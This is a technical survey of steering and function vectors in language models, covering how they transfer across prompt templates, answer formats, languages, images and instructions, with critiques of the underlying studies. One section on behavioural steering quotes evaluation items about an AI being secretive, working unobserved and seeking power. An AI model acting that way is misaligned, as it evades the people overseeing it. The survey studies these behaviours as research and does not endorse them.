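Accuracy also varies between templates much more than the averages show. With a vector from the same template, the model gives the antonym 92% of the time after "Given the word clean, the antonym is" but only 10% of the time after "clean has the opposite meaning of". Nadaf argues that wording matters mainly in the template the vector comes from, because vectors that work poorly there also work poorly in other templates, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93. That seems plausible, but the correlation appears to pool all the tasks, and some of it would arise because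 plurals are easier than synonyms in any template.

### What the prompt already tells the model

A vector from one template clearly improves accuracy in another. It's less clear that the vector supplies the task, because almost every template already names the task (one exception is "Yesterday I walk, so I", for the past tense). The prompt "The Spanish word for dog is" already specifies a translation, and Llama Base gets 56% of these prompts right without a vector. Adding the transferred vector raises accuracy by fewer than ten percentage points.

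The rise on capitals, from 8% to 63%, looks more impressive, but "The capital of France is" also makes the task clear, and the model evidently knows most of the capitals, since it scores 84% with demonstrations. A natural explanation for the low starting score, though only a guess, is that the base model continues with something like "a city of two million people". If so, the vector may only need to carry "answer immediately, in one word", which the demonstrations for any of the 12 tasks would also convey.

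The way Nadaf builds the vectors makes this more likely, because the task's name appears in both sets of prompts and the subtraction removes much of the name's effect.

Inserting an antonym vector into a capitals template would test this, but the only baselines are prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with five. Todd and colleagues' vectors helped in templates that didn't name the task, so some information about the task survives rewording, though the newer results don't measure how much.

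Reporting only the best layer and strength also makes the vectors look more effective than they are. The paper's compute budget lists about 98,000 steering configurations per model, or roughly 128 combinations of layer and strength for each pairing of templates. Nadaf scores each combination on 50 queries and doesn't describe using separate queries to choose the best one. At an accuracy of 56%, the standard error on 50 queries is seven points, and the best of 128 independent tries would score about 18 points too high by chance. These tries share the same queries, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could account for much of the ten-point gain in Spanish. It can't plausibly explain the 44-point gain for plurals. In practice, if every new template needs its own layer and strength, someone has to find them before the vector is useful there.

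The table leaves out naming a word's category, reversing its letters and flipping the sentiment of a phrase, because the vectors for these tasks scored below 10% even in their own templates. Llama Base also scores below 10% on all three with five demonstrations, so it had hardly learned the tasks in the first place. Word reversal in Gemma 2 Base is a clearer failure of the vector, since the model scores 28% with demonstrations and 8.5% with the vector. The transfer results cover only vectors that already work in their own templates, so they don't show how often a task yields a working vector.

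Accuracy without a vector also predicts accuracy with one, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has, which would mean that they select a task rather than contain it. This may well be right, but the correlation is poor evidence for it, because a vector with no effect would leave every score at its baseline and produce a correlation of 1. The gain in accuracy from adding a vector is more informative. Across the 12 tasks in Llama Base, its correlation with the baseline is only about 0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few tasks.

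Naming a word's category (a sparrow is a bird) gives better support. The vector works in Gemma 2 Base, which can do the task, scoring 90% compared with 92% for demonstrations. Llama Base scores only 9% with demonstrations and 8.5% with the vector.

### Different directions with similar effects

If each task had its own direction in the residual stream, vectors from different templates should transfer better the higher their cosine similarity. Nadaf fitted a regression that predicts transfer accuracy from task identity, then added cosine similarity as a second predictor. This raised the share of variance explained from 0.402 to 0.410 in Llama Base. The largest increase in any of the six models was 0.011.

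Once the task is known, the similarity between two vectors barely predicts whether a transfer will succeed, since vectors that point in quite different directions can work equally well and vectors that line up can both fail.

This may be because a vector of 4,096 numbers contains a part that affects the later layers and a larger part that has little effect on them. Cosine similarity would then mostly compare the parts that have little effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a paper from February 2026, gives this explanation some support.

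An orthogonal perturbation test adds a random perpendicular direction to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. Over ten random directions, steering changed by a negligible average of 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. The test is fairly weak, though, because a random direction among thousands will probably miss the directions that later layers respond to. It also doesn't rule out that vectors from different templates trigger the same procedure in different ways.

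Either way, the result complicates the location test, because a researcher can find a direction that brings out the antonym task, but it is apparently not the only one. Vectors for the same task can even be nearly perpendicular when the answer format changes, as the next section describes.

The regression should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. For Llama Base, one table lists 4,470 pairs of highly similar vectors but 6,657 highly similar pairs that fail to transfer.

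### Steering attitudes and behaviours

Steering vectors for behaviours, such as those that make a model more sycophantic or less power-seeking, have been less reliable. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of these vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

Each item is a question with two options. One is whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with the options "(A) No" and "(B) Yes". The researchers record the residual stream at the letter that fits the behaviour and at the letter that doesn't, and average the difference over many questions to get the vector. They then add the vector at several strengths and measure the logit difference between the two letters. Steerability is the slope of the logit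 difference against the strength. If one unit of the vector moves the difference from 1 to 3, the slope is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Slopes varied greatly between questions. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had balanced how often "A" and "B" were the matching answer, but some vectors still worked much better when the matching answer was one letter rather than the other.

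The study also changed the prompt by adding a sentence such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. Steerability on the changed prompts correlated with steerability on the original ones at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but was lower on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The added sentences argue for or against the behaviour, so they are a bigger change than a paraphrase. Many of the vectors were also unreliable with the original prompts, so the study is stronger evidence that the vectors are unreliable in general than that they fail when a prompt is reworded.

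Later work has mostly asked why some behaviours are easier to steer. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors from seven types of prompt. Each type had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual samples. No type was clearly best, even though the vectors often pointed in different directions, which agrees with the cosine result for word tasks. Steering worked better when the differences between matching and non-matching activations pointed in similar directions across the training examples. In a longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) suggests that steering is unreliable for behaviours that no single direction represents well.

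Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

where μ is the steering vector, ‖μ‖² is its squared length, and the two terms below the line are the total variance among the matching and the non-matching activations. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart and each is compact. It correlates with steerability at 0.76.

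To find out what the ratio measured, they built artificial activations from a known direction plus noise. In these activations, the ratio closely tracked how well the extracted vector recovered the known direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). This suggests that steering often fails because the average of the examples misses the behaviour's direction. However, the evidence from real models is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions.

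### Why words might be easier than attitudes

The contrast is weaker than these results suggest. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested task vectors and function vectors on 11 word-pair tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, in up to 36 models. They searched every layer for the best place to insert the vector, but many models still showed no improvement. Steering on word tasks is therefore not reliable in every model, and the six models in the template study may be favourable cases.

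The two literatures also use different measures. Nadaf found that steering lowered a task's average accuracy in at most 1% of cases, but the paper acknowledges that an average can rise while individual answers get worse. The word tasks could therefore also contain reversals like those in the behavioural datasets.

Some of the difference is probably real, but the following explanations are conjecture. Every antonym pair demonstrates the same relation, so averaging over examples should strengthen the signal. One question about seeking power might involve money and another a hospital committee, and the model may not treat these as the same thing. The findings on agreement and signal-to-noise fit this idea, but neither was measured on word tasks.

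Another possible explanation is conflict between the vector and the prompt. The reworded antonym templates all ask for an antonym, whereas half of the sentences that Tan and colleagues added ask for the opposite of the behaviour. However, Todd and colleagues' antonym vector often worked even in the one sentence that asked for a synonym, which suggests that a vector for a word task can work despite some conflict with the prompt.

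A third possibility is that the vectors have different functions. After "The capital of France is", a vector only has to trigger the lookup of "Paris" from the model's weights. A question about attitudes has no stored answer, so the vector may have to directly change the relative probabilities of two letters.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers indirect support. Billa built vectors that push towards one chosen answer, such as "Paris", and tested 24 pairs of categories. Steering worked best for concepts that were readable with the logit lens, meaning that applying the model's output matrix to a middle layer already gave the right word. The rank correlation between steering success and readability was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Nadaf found what looks like the opposite in Llama Base, where one vector for capitals reached 88% accuracy although the right answer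 was among the lens's top ten words at most 5.6% of the time.

These results are compatible if Billa's vectors promote an answer and Nadaf's start a procedure, because a vector that starts a procedure need not resemble any answer. Behavioural vectors could do either. Settling this would require applying the same extraction, rewording and scoring to both word tasks and attitudes, which none of these studies did.

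## Changing the answer format

Templates can word the antonym task differently, but the model's last step is usually to write the antonym, such as "dirty" for "clean". In a multiple-choice question, the model has to compare "clean" with the options in the prompt and reply with a letter.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested directly whether the representation that drives in-context learning depends on format. They used Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) and seven relations: antonym, synonym, category ("apple → fruit"), cause and effect ("rain → wet"), translation, past tense and plural. Each relation came in three formats: open-ended prompts in English, the same type of prompt in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions with four lettered options. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.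 To save computation, the multiple-choice prompts had three demonstrations instead of the five in the open-ended ones, so the formats differ in slightly more than layout.

They built function vectors much as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged each head's causal effect over all three formats, which should favour heads that help in more than one. They then looked for a second set of heads with a method that doesn't use the model's answers.

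### Scoring heads by what they group together

The method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. For each attention head, the researchers record its output at the last token of every prompt and compute the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs. They then check whether outputs are more similar when their prompts share a relation.

An antonym prompt and a category prompt, each in open-ended and multiple-choice form, are enough to show how it works. The similarity matrix for these four prompts has six distinct entries, listed here as rows for two invented heads.

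| Pair of prompts | Head 1 | Head 2 | Same relation | Same format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Category open, category choice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Antonym open, category open | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym choice, category choice | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym open, category choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Category open, antonym choice | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

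A head's score is the rank correlation between its column of similarities and a column of ones and zeros. Head 1 scores 0.83 for relation and 0 for format, and Head 2 scores the reverse. The highest possible score here is 0.83 because the ones and zeros contain so many ties. Head 1 therefore gives similar outputs for antonym prompts regardless of layout, while Head 2's outputs depend mostly on the layout.

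In the real experiment, each head's column has about 550,000 pairs. The researchers rank all heads by their relation score and add up the outputs of the highest-scoring few, as for a function vector. They call the sum a concept vector. This procedure does not measure whether a head affects the answer.

### Function vectors group by format

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same format type (open-ended or multiple choice) have a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. Function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal when one comes from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice one. Concept vectors mostly group by relation, but their mean similarity within a format type is still 0.55.

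Changing the language separates function vectors less than changing the question type. In an earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that function vectors from open-ended prompts still grouped by relation across two languages, while those from multiple-choice prompts formed a separate cluster regardless of relation.

When Opiełka and colleagues asked the model to reply with the chosen word instead of its letter, the function vectors still formed a separate multiple-choice group, so the switch from words to letters doesn't explain that cluster. The 2025 paper suggests instead that these heads are especially sensitive to whether the model must copy the answer from the prompt or generate it.

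Two function vectors can be nearly orthogonal and still share a component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part, all the parts are perpendicular to each other, and the format part is three times as long as the relation part. Two vectors with the same format but different relations then have a cosine of 0.9, while two with the same relation but different formats have a cosine of 0.1, which is nearly orthogonal. This hypothetical case reproduces both findings, even though each relation part is the same in every format.

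Opiełka and colleagues looked for a shared part in three heads of Llama 3.1 70B that rank among the top ten in each of the three formats, since a format-independent relation would most plausibly be there. Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by relation. Between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, they were again nearly orthogonal, and the researchers conclude that any abstract relation in them isn't linearly accessible in a form that all formats share. However, a cosine over the whole vector could again miss a small shared part. A better test would train a linear decoder to recognise relations from open-ended prompts and then try it on multiple-choice ones. Nadaf's finding that cosine barely predicts transfer between templates is another reason not to rely on this measure alone.

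### Two sets of heads

In each of the four models, none of the five heads with the largest causal effect is among the five with the highest relation score. When each list is extended to twenty heads, the two lists share only four heads in Qwen 2.5 7B, one in each of two other models, and none in Llama 3.1 70B.

Two random sets of five heads from the thousands in a large model would almost never overlap either. The zeros therefore show that different heads rank highest on the two scores, but not that heads scoring high on one tend to score low on the other. The scores are somewhat related further down the rankings, since in Llama 3.1 70B the top hundred heads on each score have six in common, when chance would give about two. The two kinds of head also sit at similar depths in the network.

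### Steering "salty" towards "sweet"

To find out what the vectors do, the researchers gave the models prompts that demonstrate two tasks, such as "rich → poor, pretty → ugly, funny → boring, fast → rapide, strong → fort, start →". The first three demonstrations are antonyms and the last two are English-to-French translations. An unsteered model tends to continue with French. The researchers tried to steer it back to antonyms by adding a vector from separate antonym prompts to the last token's state.

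When the query is "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gives 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows how these probabilities change, in percentage points, with vectors from each format.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | sweet +56, fresh +16 | sweet +49, fresh +8 |
| French, open-ended | su +31, dou +27 | sweet +54, fresh +9 |
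| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts makes the model start its reply with a bracket, like the answers in those prompts (such as "(d)"). It doesn't visibly make any antonym more likely. The concept vector makes "sweet" more likely whichever of the three sources it comes from.

This result is from one query, at the layer where each vector worked best. Across all seven relations, concept vectors taken from another format more often kept a positive effect, while function vectors frequently lost theirs, especially when taken from multiple-choice prompts. Some relations and models were exceptions.

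The French row failed only in part. "Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", both of which mean sweet, so the function vector applied the antonym relation to an English query but gave the answer in the language of its source. The prompt's own French answers may have helped, because function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did. The researchers take this to mean that the vector carries a general signal for a foreign language, in which case the prompt would determine which one. Both effects appeared in the larger models and were negligible in the smaller ones.

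Concept vectors seem to leave the choice of language to the prompt. A reversed version of the experiment used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. For the query "vivo" (alive), the correct answer was "muerto" (dead). Concept vectors from English antonym prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym rather than the English one, which a vector encoding "write an English antonym" wouldn't have done. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects here than in the original version.

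### Stable but weak

When source and target formats match, function vectors have the larger effect. The gap is modest for "salty" but much wider on bare queries, where concept vectors have almost no effect. The 2025 paper gives figures for antonyms, or at least for the same kind of test. In Llama 3.1 8B, function vectors worked on about 50% of zero-shot prompts and concept vectors on 14%. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 2%.

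Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already demonstrates. The mixed prompts contain three antonym pairs, so a concept vector has a task to strengthen, but a zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations. The concept vector does not meet the standard that Hendel and colleagues set, which is to replace the demonstrations altogether.

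The weakness also makes the main measure of stability harder to interpret. The researchers steered the model with a vector from the matching format and with one from another format, then compared the resulting next-word probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Concept vectors gave lower divergences in all four models, and their advantage was larger for multiple choice than for French. But a vector with no effect would give a divergence of zero, because it would leave both distributions unchanged. Concept vectors clearly do have an effect on "salty", so weakness can't fully explain their lower divergences, but it probably makes them look more stable than they are on relations where they steer weakly.

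The way the function vectors were built may also put them at a disadvantage. The head count and strength were those with the best average effect across source formats on antonym prompts. These were five heads at ten times their normal strength in Llama 3.1 70B, and a single head in Llama 3.1 8B. Todd and colleagues had used ten to a hundred heads at normal strength. Multiplying a vector by ten also multiplies any layout information it contains, which might be why a bracket gets more than half the probability.

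Opiełka and colleagues had used settings closer to the original ones in 2025, with 100 heads at normal strength for the 70B model's function vectors and three heads at ten times their strength for its concept vectors. Concept vectors from French prompts still steered better than function vectors from French prompts, so the advantage across languages doesn't depend on the later settings. The advantage with multiple-choice prompts might depend on them, because in the 2025 experiments the steering effect of both kinds of vector fell almost to baseline when they came from those prompts. The concept vectors for English and French antonyms had a mean similarity of 0.8 and steered equally well. The similarity between the vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice antonyms in English was 0.7, but steering with the multiple-choice vectors failed.

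The 2026 paper doesn't explain why the multiple-choice vectors now work. It used seven relations instead of three to select heads, and it tuned the strength for performance across formats. Either change could have helped. Until someone varies them separately, transfer from multiple choice is less well established than transfer from French.

### Does the abstract relation do any work?

One reading of these results, which the paper's title suggests, is that the models represent "antonym" abstractly but mainly answer by other means. In-context learning would then rely on a representation closer to "antonym in a multiple-choice question".

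Alternatively, the two methods may have found different parts of one process. Activation patching finds heads that can change the answer by themselves, while similarity analysis finds heads that encode the relation, and both kinds could be necessary. Opiełka and colleagues discuss this possibility, with concept heads detecting the relation and function-vector heads applying it. They also hypothesize that the concept heads instead form a parallel backup circuit.

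Patching within one format might favour heads tied to that format, which would weaken the first reading. The researchers therefore saved head outputs from prompts in one format and patched them into corrupted prompts in another. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The effect is the average rise in the probability of the right answer from patching the best single head, and the last two columns show how many of the five best heads belong to each original set.

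| From | Into | Largest effect | Function-vector heads | Concept heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French open-ended | English open-ended | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| English open-ended | French open-ended | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English open-ended | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French open-ended | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

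No concept head appears in any row, and one head in layer 31 is among the top five in every row. Patching within a single format therefore does not explain the separation between the two sets of heads.

The third row fits less well with the idea that function-vector heads are bound to a format. Patching a single head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into an English open-ended prompt raises the probability of the right word by 23 points, even though the outputs of such heads look nearly orthogonal between the two formats. One would expect this if each output had a small part for the relation and a large part for the format. Patching also keeps the head at its normal strength and leaves the layout of the target prompt intact, so the format part is less likely to dominate. Patching in the same head's output from a different relation, as a control, would make this more convincing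 by showing how much of the 23 points depends on the relation being right.

Patching into multiple-choice prompts hardly works. Without a result for patching from one multiple-choice prompt into another, it is unclear whether the signal fails to transfer between formats or no single head has much influence on multiple-choice answers.

The cross-format test measures whether one head can restore the answer when the demonstrations no longer share a relation, so it doesn't show that concept heads contribute nothing either. If they only strengthen a relation that is already present, they would fail this test and still contribute in ordinary prompts. Removing the heads while the model processes intact prompts is a better way to test whether they contribute.

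Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, removed both kinds of head from 17 models and tested them on a different task, completing abstract patterns. For example, the pattern AAABAAA might appear as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which the model should continue with "risk". Here, concept heads were those whose outputs grouped by pattern across English words, German words, symbols and both answer formats. Removing either kind lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did in all 17 models. The extra loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for function-vector heads and 20.7 for concept heads.

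So concept heads probably contribute, but less. The peaks came only after removing 12.5% and 19.5% of all heads, which in Llama 3.1 70B would be about 640 and 1,000. Sets that large are likely to overlap, so some of the damage from removing concept heads may come from function-vector heads among them. The random sets also weren't matched by layer. A pattern of repeated words is also different from a relation such as "opposite", so the concept heads in this study may not be the same ones.

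Pinier and colleagues ranked function-vector heads on open-ended prompts and tested their removal on multiple-choice ones. Removing the top 125 in Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Heads that matter when the model writes an answer therefore also matter when it chooses one. Changing the format mostly changes what these heads output and, to a lesser extent, which heads are involved.

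The abstract relation isn't the main cause of the answers, but the evidence doesn't show that it has no causal role. It is still unclear whether it feeds into the function-vector heads, and Opiełka and colleagues say that they didn't study how the two interact during a run. The two sets of heads sit at similar depths, which fits a parallel arrangement slightly better than a chain, since a head can only influence heads in later layers. However, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which some heads name the task and others then retrieve the answer, though its task-naming heads work on bare queries and may be different heads.

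The 2025 paper also found cases where the concept vector grouped with the right relation but the model gave a wrong answer. This could happen if the concept heads are a detector whose signal later layers sometimes fail to use, or if they are a backup circuit. One could distinguish these explanations by removing the concept heads and checking whether the function-vector heads still carry the relation.

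### Relations that have no common form

Opiełka and colleagues searched for concept heads by ranking heads on all seven relations together. They acknowledge that this may miss heads that serve only one relation, so the concept vector for antonyms may not be the best available.

A format-independent representation also takes more than one demonstration to form. In the 2025 experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors from prompts with a single demonstration still grouped by surface form. Adding a second demonstration produced the largest shift towards grouping by relation, and both the relation scores and the model's accuracy levelled off at about five demonstrations.

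No common form appeared for "previous" and "next". One version of the task used familiar lists, where Monday leads to Tuesday. Another used a marker, where the answer to "star code * . . dense light ." is "dense", the first word after the asterisk. The best head scored only 0.16 for grouping these by relation, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. The 70B model still got 98% of the list items and 62% of the marker items right.

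Opiełka and colleagues connect this to poor generalisation. They gave the model letter puzzles in which "abc" becomes "abd" and the answer depends on the order of the alphabet. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet and zero once ten or more letters had changed places. The connection is plausible, but the model was already wrong most of the time with the normal alphabet, and they tested only 20 prompts per alphabet. Recalling the day after Monday and finding a word after an asterisk may also be different computations that share an English word. In that case, the missing vector would reflect how people label tasks more than a gap in the model. The analysis also detects only linear structure, so it would miss a shared nonlinear representation.

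## Changing the language, the modality or the way the task is stated

The vectors so far were all taken from text and inserted into text. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) used models that accept images and text and answer in text. They tried to get "Paris" from a picture of the French flag with a vector made from word pairs such as "Greece : Athens". This changes the input more than a new template does, because the picture and the word pairs have no words in common.

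### From word pairs to images

The six tasks come in pairs that share a type of input. A country leads to its capital or its currency, an animal to its Latin name or the word for its young, and a food to its colour or its flavour. The researchers ran a model on five text examples of a task and saved its state at the token just before an answer. They then used the saved state to replace the one at the same point in a prompt containing only an image. This is Hendel and colleagues' method with an image as the query. They chose the layer using 30 examples per task and tested on 100 others.

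The table gives the average accuracy on image queries across the six tasks. Always repeating the most common answer from the examples would score 14%.

| How the model gets the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task information | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Text examples, as a vector | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image examples in the prompt | n/a | 18% | 43% |
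| Image examples, as a vector | n/a | 20% | 31% |

It's odd that the vector works better than the five examples it came from, since a prompt with all five contains at least as much information and the model can attend to it. The outputs suggest that the model doesn't use that information. Given foods paired with colours and then a picture of a romanesco, Idefics2 names the vegetable and starts making up another question. With the vector, it answers "green".

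Luo and colleagues argue that the model forms the task vector while it processes the text examples but fails to apply it to the image, and that patching forces the model to do so. In an earlier version of the paper, *Task Vectors are Cross-Modal*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) suggest that the model fails because prompts that mix text examples with an image query may be unlike its training data. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and mixed prompts don't always fail. On three tasks built from questions about everyday photographs, with long written descriptions as the text examples, Idefics2 scored 63% from the prompt and 69% with the vector.

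In Idefics2, the text vector's eight-point lead over image examples in the prompt comes from a single task, naming young animals, where it scores 62% against 12%. On the other five tasks the two are about level, at 48% and 49%. The evidence is stronger in Mantis-Fuyu, where the text vector beats image examples on all six tasks. Luo and colleagues think that image examples produce noisier vectors because the model has to recognise each picture before it can infer the task. Consistent with this, the text vector for flavour decodes to "flavor" and "taste", while the image vector decodes to "yes", "none" and "anger".

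The paired tasks partly make up for the lack of a control vector from another task. Given a country, Idefics2 names the capital with one vector (61% accuracy) and the currency with the other (40%). A vector carrying only the layout couldn't produce this difference. The evidence is weaker for flavours, where the vector scores 39% and always giving the most common answer would score 31%.

Luo and colleagues then took the vector from a different model. Idefics2 was built on Mistral and LLaVA on Vicuna, both text-only language models. Vectors from Mistral and Vicuna worked on images at least as well as the vision-language models' own, scoring 52% in Idefics2 and 37% in LLaVA. So training on images isn't needed to form the vector. It probably taught the two models to turn a picture into something their existing procedures could handle, which would again make the vector a selector. Starting from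 a text-only model isn't essential, though, since Mantis-Fuyu's developers trained it on images and text together from the start.

### From examples to instructions

A task can also be stated as an instruction. Luo and colleagues made vectors from phrases such as "The capital city of the country:" and found that, when Idefics2 was given images, these vectors worked about as well as vectors made from five examples. Averaging the two kinds of vector improved on the example vector by 18%.

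Instruction vectors could also override a question already in the prompt. When the prompt asked one question about a picture and the vector came from a different one, the model attempted the new question 36% of the time. Putting the new question in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) worked only 9% of the time. However, another model, GPT-4o, judged only whether each answer attempted the new question, not whether it was correct.

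These results suggest that examples and instructions lead to the same representation. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked at which attention heads are involved and reached a different conclusion.

The researchers used 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks. A large Llama model inferred each task from examples and wrote instructions for it, such as "Provide a word that is the semantic opposite", and the researchers kept the five that worked best. Finding the heads requires a prompt that hides the task. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text of similar length and probability, which was either random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They otherwise followed Todd and colleagues' procedure, using the 20 heads with the largest effects.

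The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions had seven heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap isn't due to chance, but most of the heads differ. The effects were also more concentrated for demonstrations. In the instruction-tuned 8B model, the average effect of the top 20 demonstration heads was about twice that of the top 20 instruction heads.

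In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. The instruction-tuned 8B model scores 8% on bare queries and 85% when given the instructions, so a score of 50% would recover about 55% of the gap for that model. Demonstration vectors did better, but Davidson and colleagues tested them mainly on prompts with shuffled answers. When they tested each kind of vector in the other's setting, both did worse, and instruction vectors declined more.

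Adding both vectors at the same layer worked better than adding either one alone in three of the four main models. Some of the gain comes from the stronger intervention, because adding one vector twice sometimes worked about as well. But doubling a single vector compared less well when the researchers used the best layer for each model, so the two vectors probably also complement each other to some extent by carrying different information.

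Davidson and colleagues also built vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and recording their outputs on the other. Both mixtures did worse than vectors that used the same kind of prompt for both steps, but the drop was usually smaller when heads chosen with instructions were recorded on demonstrations than the reverse. They conclude that the instruction mechanism uses heads that play a minor part with demonstrations, and that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability.

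Comparing models at different stages of training supports this. Demonstration vectors worked in all the released versions of OLMo 2, an open 7B model, which come from several stages of its training. Instruction vectors were weaker in the base model and improved after fine-tuning on example responses, then again after training on preferences between responses. Adding an instruction vector from the later version of a model substantially raised accuracy in three base models, though not in the Llama 3.2 family. Those three base models could evidently carry out the tasks once they had the vector, so later training may mostly have improved how a model turns an instruction into such a vector.

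Davidson and colleagues conclude that different ways of stating a task don't produce a common representation, at least for function vectors, but they accept that they can't prove none exists. Different heads could still write similar information into the residual stream. Luo and colleagues saved the whole state, which includes the sum of the heads' outputs. In Idefics2, these states grouped by task whether the task came from text examples, image examples or instructions. The two results are compatible if separate mechanisms in the model produce a similar state, but they come from different models, and nobody has made both measurements in one. There may also be more than two such mechanisms. Yang and colleagues identified "lexical task heads", whose outputs correspond to words that name the task, and found that they hardly overlap with function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

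### From one target language to another

A translation vector has to encode both the task of translating and the target language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs in three multilingual models of two to three billion parameters. They added each vector to prompts without examples and checked the models' output for 120 English words against translations in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

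Their measure is the position of the correct translation's first token when all tokens are ordered by probability:

Δrank = rank without the vector − rank with the vector

If the right token moves from 400th place to 30th, Δrank is 370. On average, the vectors improved the rank in all ten languages, mostly in the middle layers. The gains were largest for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, whose words started much lower in the ranking and so had more room to rise.

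Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token moving from 10,000th to 5,000th place gets a large Δrank but is still far from being the model's output. Also, only one translation can rank first, so if the French vector promotes translations in every language, it specifies French poorly. For "password", the largest gain in Gemma 2 2B was 11 percentage points, for an Italian word, though none of the vectors came from Italian. Todd and colleagues' French vector did get GPT-J to answer in French, so the target language isn't entirely lost, but the translation task seems to transfer more reliably than the choice of language.

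Laiyk and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to shared heads. Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten heads for each direction were common to all directions. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Todd and colleagues could use the same ten heads for tasks as different as antonyms and capitals.

Their removal experiment is more useful, because it bears on isolation, which few of the vector studies test. With u as the function vector scaled to length one, they changed the state to

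h̃ = h − α(h·u)u

which, when α is 1, deletes whatever part of h points along u. Correct translations fell in the ranking, including in languages that the vector didn't come from. Accuracy on 11 standard benchmarks mostly changed by a point or two, and the largest drop was three points. So the direction matters more for translation than for answering general questions. Those benchmarks would miss damage to antonyms or capitals, though, and these are the tasks most likely to suffer if they rely on the same heads.

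*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored the model's actual answers when it was asked to name the emotions in a sentence. The score is macro-F1, which averages over the emotions and penalises both missed and wrongly named ones. These are some of the results for Qwen3 8B, with the language of the sentence across the top.

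| Source of the vector | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Same language | 53.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 | 74.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |

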